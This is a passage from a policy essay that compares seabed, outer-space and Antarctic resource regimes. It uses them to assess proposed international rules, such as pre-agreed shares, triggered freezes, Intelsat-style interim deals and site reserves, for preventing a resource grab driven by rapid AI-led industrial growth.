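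Industry might also switch to other materials. Many electric-car batteries already contain no nickel or cobalt, and AI-driven research could produce more substitutes. Recycling would help less. MIT's *Economics Workshop Topic #0* (2022), a set of slides for the Authority, points out that metal mined today will still exist in the future through recycling. But recycling can only maintain the amount in use, so an economy that needs twice as much metal every year has to mine more. The recycled metal would also belong to whoever had bought it, so recycling would do little for a country that missed out on the mining. Substitution is a good reason to doubt a race for nickel, but not a race for energy, which every industry needs.

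Falling prices would discourage private miners. In the 1978 model mentioned earlier, about two mines' worth of nodules lowered the price of nickel by 12%. No company would dig up billions of tonnes for sale unless demand grew almost as fast as supply. Binder expects the prices of physical goods to rise at first, as investors compete for machinery and materials, and to fall later. The temptation to grab metal could therefore be strongest in the first few years. A government that wanted the metal for its own factories or weapons would care less about the market price.

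MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that abundance could weaken the motive to grab resources. If everyone could become far richer, leaders might care more about making the transition go well than about getting a slightly larger share. This is convincing for living standards, since people who are already a thousand times richer gain little from being two thousand times richer. It is less convincing for security, because a country's safety depends on how its forces compare with those of its rivals. Binder points out that if production doubles every year, a country with a two-year head start has four times its rivals' output, including weapons.

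Rivalry would also pressure countries that wanted to share or protect resources. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that authoritarian governments could grow faster by consuming less and ignoring environmental rules. In the simple model above, a country that reinvests 90% of its output grows about 42-fold in five years, while one that reinvests half grows eightfold. The second country would have reason to fear the first, even though it might still be very rich.

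Military force could matter more than any legal title. Forethought's essay *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* deliberately leaves out the possibility that other countries would use force to stop a leader. One reader on the forum LessWrong replied that even a small country could outgrow the rest with a long enough head start, as long as the others did not attack it or impose a very strong trade embargo. That condition could be hard to meet, because solar farms and mining ships on the open ocean would be easy targets, at least until their owner became too powerful to challenge.

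MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that other countries would be more likely to intervene early if a resource grab clearly broke international law. The seabed record gives this only limited support, since America's allies have objected to its licensing plans but have not announced penalties for the companies involved.

### What carries over from the seabed

| Feature | The seabed so far | An AI-driven race | Does it carry over? |
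|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Twelve years of work on mining rules while nobody mined | A field could go from 85% full to empty in under three years | No |
| Stakes | About $16 billion a year in revenue from six imagined mines | Enough energy to decide which country dominates | No |
| Number of capable actors | A few industrial countries, which need one another's companies | Probably a few countries, perhaps able to act alone | In part |
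| Reversibility | The Authority can end a contract, but damage to the seabed lasts for decades | Others might never catch up with a lead that keeps growing | In part |
| Ability to monitor | Ships work at known sites and bring ore ashore | Ocean mines and solar farms are visible, but plans to expand them may not be | Mostly, at sea |

The number of capable actors looks similar in deep-sea mining and in an AI-driven race for unowned resources, but AI may make those actors less dependent on one another. The Metals Company, a deep-sea mining firm, relies on foreign partners, which gives governments outside the United States some influence over it. A country whose robots could build its own ships and refineries would not need such partners, so other governments would lose much of that influence.

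Whether an unfair allocation can be reversed depends on what the first country to claim the resources does with its gains. If a company mines the seabed under an unfair licence, governments can later cancel the licence, tax the profits or pay compensation, although they cannot quickly restore the seabed. But if the first country uses its gains to build more factories and weapons, it may soon be strong enough to refuse such remedies.

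The most reassuring similarity between deep-sea mining and AI-driven industry is that both could be monitored. A ship mining seabed nodules has to stay above its site and send its cargo to port, and a solar farm large enough to matter would be hard to hide from satellites. But governments would also have to recognise rapid growth early, while the industry was still small.

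## Do the seabed lessons hold for outer space and Antarctica?

The history of outer space governance is much like the seabed's, but Antarctica's is different. In the 1960s governments agreed that no country could own the Moon, and they still disagree about who owns what a company digs up there. Seven countries still claim territory in Antarctica, but nobody may mine there.

### The Outer Space Treaty

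Every major space power is a party to the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. Article II bans "national appropriation" of outer space, including the Moon and other celestial bodies, by claim of sovereignty, use, occupation, or any other means. Article I leaves all countries free to explore and use space, for the benefit of all, and guarantees free access to every part of a celestial body.

The Outer Space Treaty clearly bars a country from annexing a lunar crater, but it has no rule on minerals that someone has already removed. Whether a company may own a tonne of ice from that crater depends on whether taking it counts as "use", which Article I allows, or "appropriation", which Article II forbids.

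The negotiators knew about this gap. In October 1966 the French delegate asked whether "use" included exploitation, such as extracting minerals from the Moon. The Soviet delegate replied that no activity there could justify national appropriation, but that it would be unwise to write rules for situations nobody could yet judge. Leaving the question open made the treaty easier to conclude.

Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty makes governments responsible for what their companies do in space and requires them to authorise and continually supervise those companies. On its face this is stricter than the seabed rule, under which a government that sponsors a company is not liable for the company's breach if the government was diligent. Article IX requires a government to consult other governments before an activity that might seriously interfere with their activities, but does not make clear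 whether it must then change its plans.

### Why the Moon Agreement failed

Argentina proposed rules for the Moon's natural resources in 1970. This eventually led to the Moon Agreement, which the UN General Assembly adopted by consensus in December 1979, while the seabed negotiations were still under way. Article 11 declares the Moon and its resources the common heritage of mankind and prohibits anyone from owning the resources while they are in place. The parties promise to set up an international regime for exploiting them when doing so "is about to become feasible". That regime must share the benefits equitably, with special consideration for developing countries and for countries that contributed to exploration.

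The Moon Agreement had no licensing authority, production ceiling or fees, but it attracted few members. Eighteen countries ratified it, and Saudi Arabia later withdrew. The Australian Institute of International Affairs notes that none of the remaining 17 is a major space power likely to mine independently soon. France and India signed but never ratified.

The United States joined the consensus in 1979 but soon turned against the agreement. American critics feared that equitable sharing would remove the incentive to invest. The Soviet Union had resisted the common heritage clause during the negotiations.

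Neither country had much to gain by joining the Moon Agreement. The Outer Space Treaty had already given the space powers the freedom to explore and use space, so the new agreement would mainly have added obligations. UNCLOS, by contrast, offered industrial countries navigation rights and coastal zones along with its mining rules.

### National laws and the Artemis Accords

In 1979 US Secretary of State Cyrus Vance told the Senate that the ban on appropriation covers resources only while they remain in place. Congress built on this view in the Commercial Space Launch Competitiveness Act of 2015, which lets American citizens and companies own, use and sell the space resources they obtain. As in its 1980 Act on seabed mining, Congress disclaimed sovereignty over the place but recognised rights to what companies take from it.

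Jim Bridenstine, then head of NASA, compared space mining to fishing on the high seas. UNCLOS does not allow seabed minerals to be treated like high-seas fish, but the Outer Space Treaty has no equivalent provision for resources in space.

Luxembourg passed a similar law in 2017, the United Arab Emirates in 2019 and Japan in 2021. A Japanese company needs its government's approval of a plan for where, when and how it will mine. The American act of 2015 did not create a comparable permit, and Luxembourg offered subsidies to companies that incorporated there. If governments compete for companies in this way, some may become the space equivalent of the "sponsoring States of convenience" that the Seabed Disputes Chamber warned about.

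In December 2020 NASA signed contracts to buy lunar soil from four companies. It asked for 50 to 500 grams, which would become NASA's property without having to be brought back to Earth. Jim Bridenstine, then NASA's administrator, said the purpose was to establish a norm that companies can lawfully extract resources. What countries do after joining a treaty can help settle the meaning of an unclear term, but only if it shows that the parties as a whole agree.

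The United States has also sought support through the Artemis Accords, a set of principles for space exploration that it and seven partners signed in October 2020. The signatories affirm that extracting resources "does not inherently constitute national appropriation". Uzbekistan became the 77th signatory on 19 October 2026 (Shaw, 2026, *NASA Welcomes Uzbekistan as Newest Artemis Accords Signatory*). Australia and Mexico belong to both the accords and the Moon Agreement, so signing the accords does not necessarily mean rejecting common heritage.

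The signatures are good evidence that many governments accept extraction in principle. *Legal status of abiotic resources in outer space* (Su, 2022) also finds a clear trend towards treating extraction as part of the freedom to use space. But the accords are a political commitment rather than a treaty, and the word "inherently" leaves room to argue that some mining would be appropriation. In 2020 the head of Russia's space agency called attempts to privatise the Moon illegal. Governments were still arguing in 2025 about whether national mining laws comply with Article II, according to the National Space Society's *Key Themes from the 68th Session of COPUOS* (2025).

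The accords also provide for temporary safety zones around an operation, to prevent harmful interference. These could matter more than ownership of the mined material, because the Moon has few ideal sites. Its ice lies in permanently dark craters near the poles, and some crater rims nearby get almost constant sunlight for power. The first country to put equipment in such a crater and declare a zone around it could keep others out in practice without claiming ownership. It might get much the same exclusivity that a seabed contractor needs a contract to obtain.

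### The UN talks on space resources

A UN working group is trying to agree on non-binding principles for space mining by 2027. The General Assembly might then adopt them, according to the UN space office (UNOOSA) page *Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities*. In April 2026 the United States told the group's parent body that no further binding agreements on fundamental space issues were needed, according to a transcript of the *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, Legal Subcommittee, 65th session*.

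According to *Updated draft set of recommended principles for space resource activities*, by the group's chair and vice-chair (Freeland and Ahmed, 2025), members broadly agreed on peaceful purposes, safety, environmental protection and sharing information. These subjects largely follow the Outer Space Treaty. Members did not agree on whether extraction counts as appropriation, whether countries may declare safety zones, or whether future work should cover benefit sharing and international licensing. The disputed subjects include most of what a mining company or a poor country would want to know. One member wanted countries to consider creating an international body to check compliance.

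Bracketed wording in that draft would also exclude satellite orbits and solar energy from the definition of space resources. If the wording stays in the text, the principles will not cover the energy that an AI-driven industry might want most.

The working group planned up to six meetings between September 2026 and its next annual session, according to the United Nations transcript. The main space committee has 110 members and decides everything by consensus. *COPUOS at a turning point* (Martinez, 2026) describes how the committee failed to agree on its own report in June 2026, which left it without an agreed agenda for 2027. An American objection to the term "developing countries" caused one of the disputes that slowed the session. In July, Iran's Permanent Mission to the UN in Vienna (2026) pointed out that few countries can extract space resources, which may limit access for the rest.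 Given the dispute over terminology, the committee will probably not agree soon on what developing countries should receive.

### How Antarctica got a mining ban

The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 froze the dispute over who owns the continent. The seven countries with claims keep them, other countries do not have to recognise them, and nobody can make a new claim while the treaty is in force. The Australian Institute of International Affairs considers it impossible to apply the common heritage principle there because of these claims.

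In 1977 the Antarctic Treaty's voting members agreed to refrain from mineral exploration while they worked on rules. The countries most able to mine supported this pause, whereas most industrial countries had opposed the 1969 seabed moratorium. In June 1988 the members adopted a convention on Antarctic mining. It would have created a commission to decide by consensus whether to open an area, and a smaller committee for each area to handle applications.

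The convention could not enter into force without the claimant countries, and in 1989 Australia and France refused to ratify it and called for full environmental protection instead. Two oil spills that year had strengthened the case for protection, one from an Argentine supply ship off the Antarctic Peninsula and the other from the tanker *Exxon Valdez* in Alaska. Australia, which claims about 42% of the continent, also had reason to dislike letting an international committee license mining there.

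In October 1991 the members signed the Madrid Protocol, which bans all mineral activity except scientific research. The ban has no expiry date. From 2048 any voting member can call a conference to review it, but the members cannot lift it unless binding rules on mining are in force. The United States insisted on an exit, so any country may give notice that it is leaving the protocol if the conference adopts a change that has not taken effect within three years.

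A ban on mining in Antarctica was easier to agree on than a mining regime, partly because it didn't require countries to settle their territorial claims. To license mines, the members would have had to decide who issued permits and collected royalties on land whose ownership was disputed. Under a ban, claimants could keep their claims without other countries having to recognize them.

There were also fewer countries to satisfy. Only 20 had a vote on the 1988 convention, while 151 took part in the final vote on UNCLOS. From 1982, Malaysia led a campaign at the UN to have Antarctica managed for all countries, but the Antarctic Treaty's members did not need the campaigners' consent.

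Finally, no industry was waiting to mine Antarctica. Thick ice covers nearly all of the continent, and nobody had found a deposit worth mining, so the ban took almost nothing away from anyone. The countries that want a pause on seabed mining, by contrast, face contractors with money and legal rights at stake. The Antarctic ban has lasted 35 years, but this is weak evidence that governments would respect a ban on a resource they badly wanted.

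### Should space copy the seabed regime?

Supporters of a space mining authority want to stop companies from racing to the same site. Suppose a Japanese company sends a cheap spacecraft on a three-year journey to an asteroid. Two years later, an American company launches one that takes six months. The American craft arrives half a year before the Japanese one and takes the best site, so the Japanese company loses most of its investment. An authority could assign the site before either launch, and a specialist court modelled on the Seabed Disputes Chamber could settle disputes. The authority could also check whether mining would create dangerous debris or change the asteroid's path.

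At the UN session in April 2026, Greece suggested that the working group could draw on the Authority, the international system for managing radio frequencies, and the Antarctic regime. Su would leave open both a parallel system and sharing money, but expects the major space powers to resist.

Pelton, Mishra and Vitoloni argue in *Mining the ocean floor vs mining the Moon* that unfair decisions about seabed mining now would make fair rules for the Moon unlikely. They also think that rules for shared areas on Earth do not transfer easily to the Moon, because lunar ice does not renew itself. Fish do renew themselves, but seabed nodules take millions of years to grow, so the seabed is a better model for the Moon in this respect than they suggest.

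In *Developing a Global Order for Space Resources*, Hasin criticises a "misguided fixation on the Law of the Sea". Hasin argues that governments and companies have different incentives in space, and that the law will develop through four stages: pioneers, coordination, allocation and regulation. On this view, a full regime is unlikely until its supporters have enough leverage to make the space powers accept it. This fits events so far, since the United States and its partners have acted as pioneers while the UN is still discussing basic principles. But if space industry grew very quickly, the pioneers could occupy the best sites before the allocation stage began.

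The National Space Society, an American group that promotes space settlement, rejects common heritage as a basis for sharing. Its *Benefit Sharing of Space Development and Space Resources* (2025) calls instead for equal access, with countries earning their benefits through work or investment. Equal access is worth little to a country that cannot yet reach the Moon, unless good sites are still available when it gets there.

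Countries' decisions to join a treaty seem to have depended more on its specific obligations, and what they got in return for accepting them, than on the phrase "common heritage." Critics also argue that the principle deters countries from joining, and the Moon Agreement, which includes it, has only 17 parties. But most industrial countries joined UNCLOS after the 1994 Agreement, which kept the same principle.

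There is even less evidence that common heritage has held back investment in space. The Moon Agreement does not bind the United States, and the 2015 act gave American companies the ownership rights they wanted. Planetary Resources, an asteroid-mining company that lobbied hard for the act, no longer exists. Japan's first Hayabusa mission cost more than $100 million and brought back less than a gram of asteroid dust. Costs like these are enough to explain why nobody mines in space.

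*Resource Extraction in Outer Space* (Reynolds, Verdon and colleagues, 2025) suggests two looser models. In one, countries would recognise one another's claims, as the United States and its allies did on the seabed in the 1980s. That would help companies from the participating countries but would not bind Russia or China if they stayed out.

Their other model is the 2023 treaty on marine life beyond national jurisdiction. It adopts common heritage as a guiding principle and shares benefits, partly through a fund, but no international body controls who may collect genetic material. The space powers might find this easier to accept. It would work less well for lunar ice, though, because a company could take all the ice in a crater, whereas collecting a few sponges for their genes leaves plenty for others.

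### Which patterns recur

| Pattern | Seabed | Outer space | Antarctica |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powerful states stay out | The United States is outside UNCLOS | The main space powers are outside the Moon Agreement | No; they helped write the ban |
| National law fills gaps | The 1980 US Act and similar laws in five other countries | Laws granting title in at least four countries | A 1990 US law forbade Americans to mine |
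| Early practice sets a precedent | Exploration contracts, but no commercial mining | NASA's soil contracts and the Artemis Accords | The 1977 pause led to a ban |

National laws and early practice matter for the seabed, outer space and Antarctica, but they do not always favour extraction. In Antarctica they supported restraint, because the countries able to mine there had little to gain from doing so.

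Unlike outer space and Antarctica, the seabed has an international body that licenses mining. It is also the only one of the three where developing countries gave up much of a redistributive system to bring industrial countries in. That bargain depended on the treaty offering other benefits. Anyone proposing new limits on space claims would have to offer a similar package or persuade the leading countries that the limits would protect them too.

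When the Outer Space Treaty was signed in 1967, neither the United States nor the Soviet Union could be sure of reaching the Moon first, so each gained from a rule that stopped the other from claiming it. In the seabed negotiations, it was already fairly clear which countries had the technology, and those countries resisted the strictest limits. If the same is true of AI, a ban on claims will be easier to agree on while the leading countries are still unsure which of them will be ahead.

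## Which rules could prevent a grab, and what does the seabed record say about them?

Governments could try at least six kinds of rule to prevent a resource grab. Most depend on the leading countries accepting limits before they know which of them will be ahead. Seabed negotiators reached roughly this kind of agreement early on, but it did not last. The United States proposed the parallel system in 1976, then in 1982 rejected the treaty built around it.

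### Agreeing on shares in advance

Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) suggests that the United States and China could agree to divide future resources while each still thinks it might lose. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches the most capable people at nearly all mental work. A country that already has a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning that it can take nearly everything whatever the others do, has little reason to share. Similarly, a homeowner and an insurer can both gain from a contract before a fire, but not afterwards.

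Suppose the winner of a race gets 99% of the resources and the loser gets 1%. Both countries value resources logarithmically, so going from 1% to 2% is worth as much to them as going from 40% to 80%. A country with a probability p of winning then values the race as much as a guaranteed share of

99ᵖ × 1¹⁻ᵖ = 99ᵖ percent

Each country should accept any share larger than its minimum instead of racing. The last column of the table shows the two countries' joint gain from a deal, which is what remains after each has received its minimum.

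| Leader's chance of winning | Leader's minimum share | Follower's minimum share | Joint gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9.9% | 9.9% | 80.1% |
| 70% | 24.9% | 4.0% | 71.1% |
| 90% | 62.5% | 1.6% | 35.9% |
| 99% | 94.6% | 1.0% | 4.4% |

At even odds, both countries prefer any guaranteed share above about 10% to the gamble. If the leader has a 90% chance of winning, it wants at least 63%, while the follower accepts anything above 2%. Both accept an even split until the leader's chance passes about 85%. Forethought assumes a bigger gap between winning and losing (10,000 units versus 1) and finds a joint gain of 98% at even odds and 60% at 90 to 10.

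Waiting lowers the expected joint gain even if the odds are already uneven. If the leader has a 70% chance today, and news next year will move it to either 50% or 90% with equal probability, the joint gain is 71% today but averages 58% next year.

The leader might still want to wait. If the countries always split the joint gain equally, the leader gets about 60% today. Next year it would get either 50% or 80%, which it values the same as a guaranteed 63%. The follower gets about 40% today and values waiting at only 31%. The follower can therefore offer the leader 65% now and keep 35%, which both prefer to waiting. Forethought proves more generally that delay never increases the joint gain on average.

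The result depends heavily on the assumptions. A country that valued every percentage point equally would treat even odds as worth 50% and would gain nothing from a deal. The countries also have to agree on the odds. If each believes it has a 90% chance of winning, each demands 63% and no split satisfies both.

The hardest problem is enforcement, because a country that becomes confident of winning has a strong motive to break the deal. Sanctions and a bad reputation would not deter it. Forethought suggests that the two countries could grow in step, watch each other and retaliate against small violations, so that neither could win with a single breach. They could also jointly build an AI-controlled force to uphold the agreement, or install AI systems that would penalise their own government for breaking it. Growing in step resembles Cold War nuclear arms treaties, which satellites and inspections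 helped to verify. The other mechanisms do not exist yet, so Forethought seems optimistic in being "more hopeful than not" that some combination would work.

The seabed negotiations failed because a new American administration disliked the terms, even though no country had won the race by 1982. This model leaves out that kind of failure because it treats a country as one decision-maker with fixed preferences. A real agreement would have to survive elections as well as shifts in power between countries.

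There may also be less time to agree on space than on other resources. In a November 2026 podcast, Forethought discussed why SpaceX could give the United States about 99% of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is flying. That lead would make the United States less likely to accept an even split in space. Its chance of winning would still be lower than 99%, because China might pull ahead in industry on Earth and rivals could attack launch sites.

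A comment in *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* objects that two countries expanding side by side might threaten each other, go to war or waste resources competing. The commenter would prefer to have one superintelligent AI, over which both countries have influence, coordinate the use of space. That might prevent fighting, but it would require far more trust than dividing the resources, and nobody could leave if the shared system went wrong.

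### A freeze that starts at a trigger

A triggered freeze would leave companies free to operate until a specified event and then restrict new claims. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) suggests two triggers for space. One is the start of an intelligence explosion, in which AI greatly speeds up research, including research on AI. The other is the space economy reaching 1% of the size of Earth's. The restrictions could ban certain uses or require approval from several governments.

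Officials who think large-scale space industry is decades away lose almost nothing by promising today to accept limits on it. Forethought thinks an advocate could get a clause into a new law without much opposition, such as a clause making claims outside the solar system conditional on international agreement.

The votes on earlier pauses support acting early. Most industrial states opposed the 1969 seabed moratorium, but the countries able to mine in Antarctica accepted a pause there that required them to give up little. Governments would likewise give up little when they signed a triggered freeze, but it would take effect after space resources had become valuable, when leading countries would have a reason to oppose it.

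Whether a rule takes effect can also depend on its trigger. The 15-year clock on unused reserved areas has never started because the Council must first make the Enterprise independent. Nauru triggered the two-year rule with just a letter. This suggests that AI rules should be triggered by a published measurement or a notice from any one government, rather than a vote that the leading country could block.

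Governments could still dispute the measurement. The space economy already includes satellite television and navigation, so they would have to agree on what counts towards the 1%. They would also need to act quickly after the trigger. If the space economy doubled every year relative to Earth's, it would grow from 1% of Earth's economy to the same size in under seven years. If it doubled every two months, it would take about 13 months.

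A leader might ignore the freeze. Forethought replies that the people in charge of the United States and China have reason to dislike very fast change, because they could lose their positions if the economy doubled every six months. Each side could start with a small act of restraint, such as limiting the power stations it builds each year, and continue only if the other did the same. This could work for power stations, which are hard to hide, but it would be much harder for research, where a country might get far ahead before its rival noticed.

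### Temporary agreements and Intelsat

The best precedent for a temporary agreement is Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia set it up in 1964 under interim agreements and committed to negotiating permanent ones later.

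The United States was guaranteed a majority and started with 60.1% of the votes, which depended on telephone traffic. Important decisions needed another 12.5%. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5% between them, so the United States had to win over some Europeans. For some of these decisions, including budgets and launches, the extra share needed fell to 8.5% after 60 days of deadlock. The Europeans could therefore delay such a decision but not block it.

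Each side expected the balance of power to change. The United States wanted a quick success in the space race and cared most about early choices, especially choosing a type of satellite that poor countries could use with simple ground stations. European governments could not yet build a rival network, but they expected their position to improve. Talks on permanent terms began in 1969, and the new agreements took effect in 1973. They capped the American vote at 40% and ended the management role of COMSAT, the American company that had run the system.

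This is good evidence that a leading country will sometimes give up power on schedule, although the United States would not accept the seabed treaty's review conference. One likely reason for the difference is that the United States needed foreign ground stations and an international agreement on radio frequencies for its satellites, while an American mining company needed much less from the countries that would have voted on new seabed terms.

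Calling an arrangement temporary is not enough to end it. Congress meant the 1980 US Act as a stopgap but set no expiry date, whereas the Intelsat agreements required the United States to convene a conference.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* uses Intelsat as the model for an international AGI project. *Thoughts on AGI and world government* says that the first such project could become a de facto world government, so it recommends time-limited interim rules. Both are about who controls the AI, and that would probably also determine who could use it to take resources.

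Renewing an agreement could favour the stronger side. Suppose two countries are equally likely to win a contest over resources and agree to share them equally for 20 years. If one has a 90% chance of winning when the agreement ends, it will demand at least 63% of the resources. Both countries can foresee this and may race to be ahead on the renewal date, and that race could break the agreement before it expires. In the 1960s the United States expected its lead to shrink, but a country leading in AI might expect its lead to grow. It would then have less reason to offer better terms later, and the other countries would have more reason to fear renewal.

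Forethought acknowledges this weakness but argues that governments risk less by signing an agreement that expires, and that a review clause may have made the 1959 Antarctic Treaty possible. Renewal dates therefore make more sense for rules on using resources, where governments may learn something, than for rules on dividing them between rivals.

### An emergency convention

In *A global convention to govern the intelligence explosion*, a research note of January 2026, Forethought proposes that countries negotiate only when the need becomes obvious. The plan has four steps:

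1. **Threshold.** Governments agree in advance on benchmarks for AI progress, investment and economic growth. A panel of experts uses them as guidelines and decides when the intelligence explosion has begun.
2. **Pause.** The United States keeps an earlier promise to stop developing frontier AI for one month.
3. **Admission.** Other countries may send delegates if they also pause, let others verify it and do not try to steal AI models.
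4. **Treaties.** Delegates draft agreements on subjects with few existing rules. These include ocean surface for solar power, deuterium from seawater for fusion, and resources in space.

The threshold should come late enough that politicians take the problem seriously and AI can help with the negotiations, but early enough that other countries can still put pressure on the leading country, for instance by withholding equipment it needs. According to the note, the United States will probably make most of the final decisions, because a more equal arrangement would be less feasible.

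A month is very little time, given that seabed negotiators needed nine years to write Part XI and four more to revise it. Even the UN Charter, which 50 countries signed in 1945 after a two-month conference in San Francisco, was mostly worked out beforehand, as van der Merwe and Hadshar show in *Research note on the UN Charter*. A US State Department official began planning in 1939, and one subcommittee met 45 times in nine months. The great powers had agreed on the main structure by 1944.

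A month might be enough to finish treaties that governments had already drafted. Forethought similarly argues that a planned convention would encourage people to work on the issues earlier. The preparation could therefore matter more than the month itself. Preparation could include something like the MIT mining model, which gave seabed delegates figures they could all examine.

The leading country also has an obvious reason not to stop. Forethought replies that a pause would reduce the risk of theft, supply cut-offs and pre-emptive attack, and that the United States would lose little by pausing if its lead were much longer than a month. This is a reasonable case for a short pause, but an earlier administration might have made the promise, and the United States would have to decide whether to keep it. A law would be more reliable than a presidential statement, although Congress could repeal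 it.

One reader commented that some countries might offer larger concessions because they do not expect the threshold to be reached. That could help negotiators get signatures, but would give governments a reason to back out once the threshold was reached. *The International AGI Project Series* (Forethought, 2026) says in its summary that it is unclear whether enforcement would work in practice.

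### Tradeable rights for everyone

People could also own unclaimed resources directly. *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, a Foresight Institute paper by Peterson, Miller and Duettmann, develops a proposal that the engineer Eric Drexler published in 1986 as "Inheritance Day". Everyone alive on a chosen day would get an equal share of the unclaimed resources in space. People could sell part of their share immediately, but a trust would hold most of it and release it gradually, to protect inexperienced owners from early mistakes.

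Peterson and colleagues expect advanced AI to make human skills nearly worthless and capital extremely productive, so people without capital would have nothing to trade. Giving them unowned resources avoids both a fight over taking property from its current owners and a wasteful race to occupy sites. In theory, if ownership is clear and trading is easy, the resources will end up with those who can use them best, regardless of who gets them first.

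Under UNCLOS, by contrast, no individual has a share of the Area's minerals to sell. If the Authority divided the $709 million a year from the six-mine example equally among everyone on Earth, each person would get about nine cents a year. The proposal makes sense only if AI makes each person's share of space resources worth vastly more than that.

Nauru and Tonga lacked the equipment to use the reserved areas themselves and had to rely on foreign investors. People who owned a share of an asteroid but had no equipment would be in a similar position. Forethought gives a more worrying example from Russia in the 1990s, when the government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of national wealth. Most people were struggling with hyperinflation and quickly sold their vouchers for trivial sums, which left a small group of insiders very rich. Forethought suggests limiting how much of a future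 claim anyone can trade early on, perhaps to 10%.

Even well-informed trading could produce lasting inequality. *contra ai 2040 on permanent inequality* objects to a scenario in which some people buy up others' galaxies and property rights in space permanently reflect the distribution of wealth before AGI. The people at the bottom would be rich by 2026 standards but would stay at the bottom. A trust would slow this, but only a ban on sales would prevent it, and a ban would also prevent the trades that are supposed to put the resources to good use.

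Nobody has worked out what an equal share of space would be, because people disagree about how much a nearby asteroid is worth compared with a distant star. One party could divide the resources and another could choose, much as in seabed site banking, but that method is simple only for two parties.

The shares would also be worthless unless countries with rockets respected them. Voters in those countries would own shares too, which might encourage their governments to respect the system. But a leading country's government could instead divide the resources among its own citizens, giving them a stake in the grab.

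### Setting sites aside for latecomers

Site banking could be adapted to space. A company that wanted to mine a crater or an asteroid would survey two sites of equal value and give up one for countries that could not get there yet.

If industry is growing very fast, the leader loses little time by leaving half of a resource for others. In the example where nodule mining doubles every year, miners would take half of the Clarion-Clipperton Zone in just under 12 years and all of it in just under 13. A leader that left half for others would therefore run out only a year earlier. But this also makes the reserve fragile, because the leader could take the other half within a year, when it was most powerful.

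The seabed record gives some support to reserving sites for latecomers. Reserved areas survived the 1994 concessions, probably because they required little from companies beyond extra survey work. But a Canadian company now controls some of them, so latecomers would need money and equipment as well as a reserved site. They would also need a clear rule for determining who really controls the company that uses it.

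If nobody can use the reserved sites, people lose the benefits they could have had from them. Renting the reserve out for short periods would keep the sites productive, and the income could go to the countries the reserve was meant for. But a tenant with robots and power plants on a site might refuse to leave. A stricter rule would postpone all use. The Policy Center for the New South, a Moroccan research institute, publishes an argument for preserving the seabed's riches for future generations until technology allows sustainable exploitation. That would protect latecomers from a grab, but it would also make them wait for any benefits.

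### What would make a bargain hold

Forethought published four of these six proposals, so their overlap is not independent support. The conditions below are mostly inferences from how the seabed regime and other agreements have fared.

An agreement to prevent a grab has to include the states capable of one. The UN's founders accepted this when they gave the great powers a veto. Congress had kept the United States out of the League of Nations and insisted on a veto this time, and Stalin demanded one too. Van der Merwe and Hadshar also report that American and Soviet vetoes left the UN largely ineffective during the Cold War.

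Seabed negotiators offered the United States similar protection in 1994, but it still did not ratify. A future agreement could give special votes and guaranteed shares only to countries that had ratified it. The members could then go ahead without the leader and would not have to give it anything until it joined.

Payments should rise automatically with profits. Under the 1982 rules, a company owed a fixed $1 million a year from the start of its contract, which would be trivial for an operation that had grown a thousandfold. The same treaty's profit share, which rose to 70%, would have kept up much better. Governments would have to write such a schedule into the original contracts, because the 1994 Agreement lets contractors refuse later changes.

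Default rules should not reward delay. If the Authority's members fail to agree, the need for consensus helps those who oppose mining, while the two-year rule helps a company that wants to mine, so each side can hope to gain from stalling. A better default would be one neither side likes. For example, if governments missed a deadline, a few companies could start on a small scale, with most of their profits held in escrow until the rules were ready. This would also limit how much a leader could take in the meantime.

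Monitoring has to detect preparations as well as finished projects, because a country could build up its robots and AI systems out of sight. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes to postpone superintelligence until developers can build it safely, and to verify limits on AI training by tracking AI chips. The tracking data could also give other countries early warning of an industrial expansion. The proposal includes a staged path to the full agreement because its authors do not expect governments to adopt it soon.

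Finally, leaving has to carry serious consequences while other countries still have influence over the leader. The United States has faced few consequences for staying outside UNCLOS. Trade and port measures would have little effect on a country that could make everything it needed.

AI chips offer more influence for now. Forethought points out that Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan supply essential parts of the chip industry and could bargain with the leader early in an intelligence explosion. They could make supplies conditional on a resource agreement, but this would work only until the leader could manage without those supplies.

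### The case against early rules

Early rules can also do harm, because the people who write them know too little. Forethought acknowledges this risk and compares early deals to the long-term contracts that societies do not let children sign, since in both cases the signers may not understand what they are giving up. A bad division of space resources could be much harder to undo than a bad employment contract.

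The production ceiling in the 1982 seabed treaty supports this worry. If seabed mining had become a large industry, the ceiling could have kept useful metal off the market. A rule that held back solar power or fusion could do far more harm, especially in poor countries that need cheap energy.

But governments removed the ceiling before anyone had mined under it. This was fairly easy because no company was profiting from the old rules. Correcting a mistake would be much harder once a country had built its economy on the resources it had been allowed to take. Doing nothing in the meantime could also close off options, because the first country to arrive could decide for everyone else.

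Early rules may be wrong, which is a good reason to keep them narrow. Forethought suggests capping the share of future resources that early deals can commit, and letting an agreed arbiter cancel deals that were clearly unwise when made. Governments could also exempt small projects and research, so that companies could test the technology and show what the resources are worth. A limit on how much one country may claim is easier to justify in advance than a production formula, because it does not require forecasting metal prices or energy demand.
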